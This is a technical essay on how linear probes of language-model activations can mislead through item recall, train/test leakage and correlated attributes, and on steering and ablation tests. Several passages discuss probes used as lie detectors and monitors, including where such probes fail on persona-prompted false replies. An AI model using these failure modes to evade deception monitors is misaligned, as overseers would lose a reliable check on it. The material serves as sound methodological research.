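Some item recall can also survive in a paired design if the model encodes the label partly in a way specific to each item, the term y·v_i introduced earlier. Pairing cancels u_i but not v_i, which adds 2|v_i|²/n to the score of a fitted item on its correct side. With the earlier shares of 30% for items and 5% for interaction, this addition is 10/n. It helps the probe whether the item's label stays the same or reverses, whereas the item part in an unpaired design hurts the probe when the label reverses. Reversing the labels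 of fitted items therefore no longer reveals the remaining recall, so the researcher has to test unseen items.

### Subtracting each item's average

Researchers can also centre the activations by item, which means averaging all versions of an item and subtracting that average from each version. If an item has one positive and one negative version, centring leaves

+½(h₊ − h₋) and −½(h₊ − h₋)

and the item vector is gone. This doesn't change the mean-difference direction, because the difference between two averages is the average of the differences. Centring matters when some items have more true versions than others, since their vectors would not otherwise cancel. It does nothing about markers.

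Subtracting each item's average also fails completely if every version of an item has the same label, as in a dataset of rewordings. The average is then y·c + u_i, so subtracting it removes the concept too, and d is exactly zero.

Centred pairs can also leak between training and test sets, like the differences between replies in Kirin's preference study. Each row is the negative of its partner, so a linear probe without an intercept gets both right or both wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which member of each pair is positive. There is nothing to learn, but if a split puts one member of every pair in each set, logistic regression with more dimensions than pairs can fit the whole training set and score 100% on the test set. With an 80:20 split by row, about 80% of test rows have a partner in training. The probe gets all of those right and averages 50% on the rest, so its overall accuracy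 is about 90%.

A mean-difference probe leaks less. Out of P pairs, about 0.64P fall entirely in the training set and enter d with double weight, while 0.32P are divided and enter it once. On test rows from the divided pairs, accuracy is about

Φ(sqrt(D/(2.88·P)))

With D = 100, that is 62% for 400 pairs and 82% for 40. An item-level split brings both methods back to 50%.

The usual shuffled-label baseline does not detect this leak. If each row gets its own random label, a row's label no longer predicts its partner's, and test accuracy drops to 50% even though the leak is still there. A better baseline flips the labels of both rows in randomly chosen pairs.

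### Grouped and ungrouped truth probes

The 2024 online report *how well do truth probes generalise* compared probes with and without item centring. The centred, or "grouped", versions subtracted the average activation over all the answers to a question from each answer's activation. The report fitted eight kinds of probe to LLaMA-2-13B-chat, using 18 datasets and ten layers. Each fit used 400 questions, and each test used up to 2,000 different ones.

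Grouping clearly improved principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation without using labels. It made less difference to logistic regression, and it made none to the mean-difference probe for the reason given above. This fits the additive model. In raw activations, the greatest variation often comes from the items, so an unsupervised method benefits most from removing that variation.

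The comparison provides little evidence about recall, because all the tests used new questions and most ranked answers to the same question. In those rankings, the question's contribution to the score is the same for every answer and cancels, even for an ungrouped probe. The report also measured "recovered accuracy", a probe's accuracy divided by that of the best probe fitted on the test dataset. If the best probe is right 60% of the time on a two-answer dataset, guessing is right 50% of the time and has a recovered accuracy of 83%, so a high average can include datasets on which the probe learned nothing.

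Kirin made a similar comparison in 2026 with logistic regression, testing the probes on 8,000 held-out pairs of replies. A probe trained on the difference between two replies picked the preferred one in 61.5% of pairs. A probe trained on single replies picked it in 60.8% of the same pairs, a gap of 0.7 points (95% interval −0.2 to 1.7). With activations from all four of the model's passes through its layers, the gap was 1.3 points (interval 0.3 to 2.3). The penalty on large weights was twice as strong for the difference probe, so even this small gap may not come from grouping.

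Cancelling the item in testing made more difference. The single-reply probe was 54.9% accurate when it labelled one reply at a time. If its scores are roughly normal, it would rank two unrelated replies correctly about 57% of the time. The observed 60.8% for two replies to the same conversation implies that about 60% of the variation in its scores comes from what the replies share, mainly that conversation. A monitor that scores one input at a time can't subtract this shared variation, however its developer fitted the probe.

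### More items, more varied items and whitening

As the earlier formulas showed, adding items reduces recall but not the effect of a correlated attribute. Adding more varied items reduces that effect only if it brings the attribute's average correlation with the label closer to zero. Three equally large sources with correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 average 0.8, while two with 0.8 and −0.8 average 0, so the effect cancels.

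*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives evidence for fitting probes on varied data. In Llama-3.3-70B, linear probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on new examples of the kind of data they were fitted on. But a probe fitted on "expectation inverted" lying scored about 0.28, which is below chance, on five other kinds of true and false statement. A probe fitted on all the kinds together did well on each. The reversal resembles the effect of a correlated attribute. The pooled result shows that a shared direction exists for these datasets, but not how the pooled probe would do on another kind.

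Whitening rescales activations so that every direction in the data has the same variance and no two are correlated. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) studied it as a remedy for attributes that vary a lot and correlate with the label. In one of their simulations, the attribute agrees with the label in 90% of rows and is five times as large as the concept. A plain mean-difference probe on this data would give the attribute 20 times as much influence on the score as the concept. Whitening reduces the attribute's influence to about 2% of the concept's, according to their theorem.

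Whitening has had mixed results on real data. Holstege and colleagues fitted logistic regression to a network's activations on Waterbirds, a set of images in which each type of bird usually appears against a particular background. Whitening raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by 13.5 points. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the label for how two sentences relate is correlated with negation words. Whitening also can't help when the attribute and the label agree on every row used for fitting, as association and truth do on affirmative city statements.

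Whitening can greatly increase a probe's recall of individual items. Holstege and colleagues prove that with more dimensions than rows and classes of equal size, a classifier on whitened data can give every fitted row a score of exactly +1 or −1, whatever the labels. Their classifier is the sum of the positive rows minus the sum of the negative rows, which is the mean difference multiplied by a constant. In the running example with D = 100, 50 items per class and no concept, whitening would therefore raise the mean-difference probe's accuracy on fitted items from 84% to 100%, while accuracy on unseen items would stay at 50%.

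A partial correction avoids this extreme. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, add a constant λ to the variance in every direction before inverting the covariance matrix. A very large λ gives the plain mean difference. As λ approaches zero with too few examples, the direction becomes the part of the mean difference that lies outside all the variation within the classes. Every fitted row in a class then gets the same score, so the probe fits any labels perfectly. A given λ can be large for one model and negligible for another, because the average variance per component is about 0.01 in their LLaMA model and 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model.

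In the online comparison of truth probes, linear discriminant analysis, which uses the covariance correction, generalised worst of the eight methods. A *Geometry of Truth* co-author replied that the correction had also improved results within a dataset but weakened transfer in their work. Recall of individual questions doesn't explain this, since the within-dataset tests used new questions too. The covariance measured on one dataset may be the wrong correction for another.

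### When the label cannot be reversed

Negation can serve as a control for truth, but not for many other concepts. A sentence saying that someone lacks ambition is still about ambition, so a probe for the topic should give it a high score. For such concepts, a researcher can write matched controls. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) did this for ambition, envy, democracy and investigation in *What are They Thinking?*. They took sentences from old books as templates and had a language model write two new examples from each, one with the concept and one without. They used a second prompt to label the results and kept only pairs with opposite labels. In one pair, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers, while Sarah posts that she needs followers to see something.

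Such a pair shares its sentence structure, which cancels in d, but the names and most of the other words differ. Over thousands of pairs, differences unrelated to ambition average out, leaving the words typical of ambition. In Llama-3-8B, a linear probe for ambition reached 91% at layer 15 and 92% at the last layer, but the average of the input word vectors, taken before the model had processed the sentence, was enough to reach 87%. The matched controls therefore left most of the vocabulary difference in place.

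A researcher could also hold out whole topics. Abdelwahab and colleagues had their examples written for 11 settings, including sport, politics and music, so a probe could be fitted on ten and tested on the eleventh. That would remove any advantage from familiar items or from words tied to one setting, but not the advantage from words such as "aim", which signal ambition in every setting.

They also let the label change within one text. Each of 50 stories per concept had 32 sentences, with the concept present in only two. When the probe was applied to the latest token, its output, averaged over the stories, rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell again afterwards. Recognising the story can't explain the change, because the earlier part of the story stays in the context, but vocabulary still could.

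When the items are claims, the researcher can follow each one with "Yes" or "No", so that changing the answer reverses the label. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) did this with safe and harmful claims. Accepting a safe claim and rejecting a harmful one count as the same position, so neither the claim nor the answer predicts the label on its own. This changes the concept from harmful content to endorsement of harmful content. They used an unsupervised probe that relies on consistency between the two answers, not a mean-difference probe.

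They also replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which tests whether an extra word is enough to produce an effect. In the larger models, this replacement changed two measures of consistency by 0.274 and 0.322 on average. The same measures differed by only 0.030 and 0.073 between negated pairs and a set that included independently worded pairs. Those averages cover only layers where the probe was at least 62.5% accurate.

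A change of context can do the same for deception. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) describe a dataset they made in which truthful replies came from a model's default assistant and false ones from personas such as a flat-earther. The system prompt, the instructions at the start of the conversation, therefore predicted the label perfectly. To remove this marker, they placed both replies to each question after the same persona prompt. Many of the eight linear probes they took from earlier work failed on these pairs.

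True and false replies still differ in other attributes, including how likely the reply is, whether it fits the persona's beliefs and whether it follows instructions. The researchers built a separate test for each attribute that sets it against truth. In the instruction test, for example, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the reply is either the correct "(13)" or the wrong "[11]". Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe, fitted on simple facts plus correct and incorrect answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three. This result supports crossing attributes with the label, but the same group designed both the probe and the tests, and the added training examples directly target one of the tests. Devbunova applies the same idea to evaluation awareness by crossing format and context.

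### What a probe study should report

- The definition of an item, the number of different items in each class, and how many appear with both labels.
- The unit of the split and the number of units on both sides of it. Kirin recommends counting them, and the count should be zero.
- How the study chose the layer and token position, and whether it centred or whitened the activations. Any λ should be relative to the average variance.
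- Accuracy at the original threshold and AUROC, separately for seen and unseen items and for kept and reversed labels.
- The score of a text-only classifier and of a control with one random label per item, or one random flip per centred pair.
- The words and phrases that best separate the classes after balancing. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes creative-writing data in which balancing length and removing duplicates had missed a template left by a moderator bot.
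- Differences in how the two classes were collected. In the same work, a probe on captions fell from 0.996 to 0.730 after both classes had the same presentation.
- The number of identical inputs after shortening. In Kirin's second version, a length limit had cut off the differing replies in 615 of 8,000 held-out pairs.
- Results in both orders when an input contains two alternatives. One of Kirin's nonlinear classifiers scored 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second.

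## What steering and ablation add

The tests so far read a model's activations without changing them, so they can't show whether the model uses the direction d. To find out, researchers change the activations while the model runs and measure the effect on its answers.

### Adding d and projecting it out

*Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to the activation at one layer:

h′ = h + α·d/|d|

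The number α sets the strength. If d stands for truth, a positive α should make the model more inclined to call a statement true, and a negative α less inclined. *Ablation* removes whatever part of the activation lies along d:

h′ = h − (d·h/|d|²)·d

After ablation, d·h′ is zero for every input, so the probe can no longer tell inputs apart. If the model needs d to answer, its answers should get worse.

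Steering adds α·d/|d| to the activation, where d is the probe's direction. For a small α, this changes an output, such as the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE", by about α·(w·d)/|d|, where w is the gradient of that output with respect to the activation. An effect therefore shows that d overlaps with something the output depends on, which could be the concept, traces of the fitted items or a correlated attribute.

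Projecting out a mean-difference direction d makes the two class means identical on the fitted items, which by the theorem of Belrose and colleagues leaves linear probes nothing to use there. On unseen items, the expected difference between the classes is 2c, and ablation removes only the part of it along d. In the running example (D = 100 and s² = |c|² = 1), half of the squared length of 2c remains with 50 items per class, and five sixths with ten. If the model's answers don't change after ablation, it may be using what remains of the difference.

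### Function vectors and concept vectors

A vector can steer a model strongly and still depend on the format of the prompts it came from. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared two kinds of vector for relations between words in Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B). Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation and then a query.

The seven relations were antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. There were 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total.

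Both kinds of vector are sums of the outputs of a few attention heads, the units that move information between token positions. For a *function vector*, the researchers chose heads by their effect on the answer:

1. Break the relation in the examples, for instance by changing "hot → cold" to "house → cold", so that the model is less likely to answer "dirty" to "clean".
2. Replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts.
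3. Record how much the probability of the correct answer rises, averaged over relations and formats.
4. Keep the heads with the largest increases.

For a *concept vector*, they chose heads by how similar their outputs were across formats:

1. Record a head's output on all the prompts and calculate the cosine similarity of every pair.
2. Mark a pair 1 if both prompts show the same relation, whatever their format, and 0 otherwise.
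3. Calculate the rank correlation between the similarities and the marks.
4. Keep the heads with the highest correlations.

The two methods picked different heads from similar layers. Their top five heads did not overlap in any model, and their top twenty shared at most four. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In the larger Llama model, function vectors from prompts with the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. The average for concept vectors was 0.55, so they also contain some information about the format.

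For the steering test, the researchers wrote ambiguous prompts that mixed three examples of one relation with two of English–French translation. The models tended to translate the query, and the researchers tried to steer them towards the other relation by adding a vector to the activation at the last token. For the query "salty", the larger Llama model initially gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The largest increases, in percentage points, were:

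| Vector taken from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English (same format) | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31 and "dou" +27, which begin French antonyms | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

These figures come from a single query, and the researchers had tuned the strength and the number of heads on antonym prompts. Over 100 prompts per relation, function vectors typically produced larger gains when the formats matched but often lost them when the formats differed, especially if the vectors came from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors produced smaller but steadier gains. A vector can therefore change the model's output without being invariant to format, as with the opening bracket, which the vector did cause but which has nothing to do with antonyms.

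Neither kind of vector is a mean difference. A function vector is an average with nothing subtracted, so one computed from multiple-choice prompts keeps everything those prompts have in common. If the format accounted for 90% of the squared length of each vector, two antonym vectors from different formats would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, even if the concept made up the other 10% and was identical in both. So near-orthogonality alone doesn't show that the concept part changes.

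There is some evidence of content shared across prompt formats. When Opiełka and colleagues moved head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into broken open-ended English ones, the best head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.23 on average. Subtracting the average head output for synonyms from the average for antonyms within one format would cancel the part due to format and give a better comparison with a mean-difference probe.

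Item recall is unlikely to explain the steering results. The steering prompts differed from those used to build the vectors, and the researchers added the same vector for every query. A fixed vector might favour a few common words, but it could hardly store the answers to 100 different queries.

Concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they seem to strengthen a relation that is already present. Some concepts may not have an invariant direction. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), from the same group, found none for "previous" and "next".

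### A date probe the model does not need

A probe can also be accurate even when its direction has almost no effect on the answers. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, asked language models how many days lie between two dates. They fitted a ridge regression probe to predict the sine and cosine of a date's position in the year, an encoding that places 31 December next to 1 January. At layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, the probe had an R² of 0.98 on held-out prompts.

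They then searched the same layer for a four-dimensional subspace (all the combinations of four directions) that the model's answers depended on. Gemma answered 42% of the questions correctly before any ablation. Removing different subspaces had these effects:

| Subspace removed | Average angle to the causal subspace | Fall in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 87.9° | 0.6 |
| Random, average of 25 | 87.6° expected | 0.04 |
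| Four directions of greatest variance | 86.7° | 18.5 |
| Found by causal search | 0° | 42 |

In three other models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, removing a subspace found in this way cost 44 to 51 points.

The probe was no closer to the causal subspace than a random subspace would be. This comparison uses the angle between two subspaces, which is an average of several angles. The first is the angle between the two closest directions, one from each subspace. Each later angle is found the same way, among the directions perpendicular to those already chosen. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the squared cosine of these angles averages k/d. Gemma's activations have 2,304 components, so for k = 4 the average is 4/2,304, or about 0.0017, which corresponds to 87.6°.

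Being almost perpendicular to the causal subspace doesn't by itself show that a subspace is irrelevant. The four directions of greatest variance were almost perpendicular to it, yet removing them lowered accuracy by 18.5 points. Fadnavis and colleagues derive a limit on the ablation effect from the angle, but they assume that activations vary equally in every direction. Real activations don't, so the measured fall in accuracy is better evidence than the angle.

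The collapse to 0% also needs careful interpretation. The search method, Distributed Alignment Search, is normally used to find a subspace that carries a particular variable, and success requires a specific new answer. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, moving the input month from a prompt about January into "one month after July" should make the model answer "February". Fadnavis and colleagues instead searched for a subspace whose removal changed the loss. They say they minimised the loss, but the search evidently maximised it, because they report final values near −105 and a negative log-likelihood can't be negative.

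The subspace may encode the format of the questions as well as the duration. After the researchers removed it, none of the model's answers began with a number. The features extracted from the activations that aligned most with the subspace responded to forms of "to be", which are part of the question's wording. On questions with different wording, removal lowered accuracy from 17.5% to 8.5%. Accuracy on simple sums and counting stayed at 100%, so the damage wasn't completely general.

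The probe result is more secure, but the probe may have detected little more than which date was in the prompt. The data contained 365 dates in ten templates each, and the researchers split them by prompt or by template, so almost every test date also appeared in the fitting set. Recognising the words in the dates may be enough for a high score, since a probe on an untrained Pythia model reached an R² of 0.956.

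### Why the fitting method matters

The calendar result may not extend to mean-difference probes. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how the penalty in ridge regression changes a probe's direction. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. The formula shows why an unpenalised probe can rely on a direction with hardly any variance: a small accidental covariance is enough. With a very large λ, the weights become proportional to the covariance, which for two classes gives the mean difference, so a mean-difference probe doesn't inflate quiet directions in this way.

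They tested the effect on 8,000 prompts about people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. For each candidate direction, they replaced one person's component along it with another person's, then checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved to match:

| Direction | Squared error after the swap | Angle to the direction found by causal search |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | 13.7 | |
| Regression without a penalty | 13.7 | 84.7° |
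| Ridge regression, λ chosen by the effect of the swap | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Causal search | 6.4 | 0° |

The unpenalised probe had the lowest error in predicting birth years for the people it was fitted on, but moving its component had no effect on the model's predictions. Increasing λ beyond the best value made the swaps less effective, so the mean-difference limit was not the best choice here either. Emneby and colleagues used the same people to fit the directions and test the swaps, so this experiment doesn't measure item recall.

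The calendar probe shows one sign of the same problem. Ablating a four-dimensional version of the probe removed about 3% of an activation's length, less than the 4% removed by ablating a random subspace. A stronger penalty, or the covariance direction itself, might have had a larger effect on the model's answers.

### A steering test for item recall

Comparing the effect of steering on fitted and unseen items is not enough to detect recall. For small α, adding d changes the output by about the same amount on every input if the gradient is similar across inputs, even if d consists entirely of traces of the fitted items. The test therefore needs control directions that contain item traces without the concept. For truth, a researcher could proceed as follows:

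1. Divide the items into two halves, and use only the first to calculate d and choose the layer and α.
2. Calculate control directions from the same items after shuffling their labels, with one label per item. Also draw random directions, and scale all the directions to the same length.
3. Steer on fitted and unseen items, each in the original wording, reworded and negated, and measure the change in the model's preference for "true" over "false".
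4. Assign new letters to the two answers on each trial, as in the secret-bit game.

Shuffled-label directions are a stricter control than random directions. If the output depends only on c, the effect of a push of fixed length is proportional to its cosine similarity with c. In the running example, the true-label direction has a cosine of about 0.41 with ten items per class, 0.71 with 50 and 0.98 with 1,000. A shuffled-label direction typically has a cosine of about 0.14, positive or negative, because it lies among the 100 directions in which the items vary. A random direction in a model with 4,096 components typically has a cosine of 0.016. Item traces alone could therefore produce about nine times the effect of a random direction.

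On unseen items, the possible results would be:

| What d carries | Affirmative statements | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of the whole sentence | towards "true" | towards "true" |
| Association between the two names | towards "true" | towards "false" |
| Traces of fitted items | similar to shuffled-label directions | similar to shuffled-label directions |

The second row assumes that the researcher adds d before the layer where the model takes "not" into account. A larger effect on fitted items than on unseen ones would also suggest recall, because a real model's response isn't perfectly linear.

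No study appears to have run this test in full, although several have used parts of it. Marks and Tegmark steered with directions fitted on city statements and measured the effect on statements about Spanish words, so recall of the cities cannot explain the effect. Opiełka and colleagues used new prompts and changed the format, but reported no comparison with random or shuffled-label directions. Fadnavis and colleagues compared their ablations with ablations of random subspaces, but not with ablations of subspaces fitted to shuffled labels.

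*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) comes closest to the shuffled-label control. The study repeated its whole fitting procedure on prompts with no real-world content, and also drew random directions of the same rank. Both controls test what a probe could read from the activations, so neither shows what would happen under steering. Researchers could apply the same controls when they ablate a memorisation direction or steer a model's preferences.
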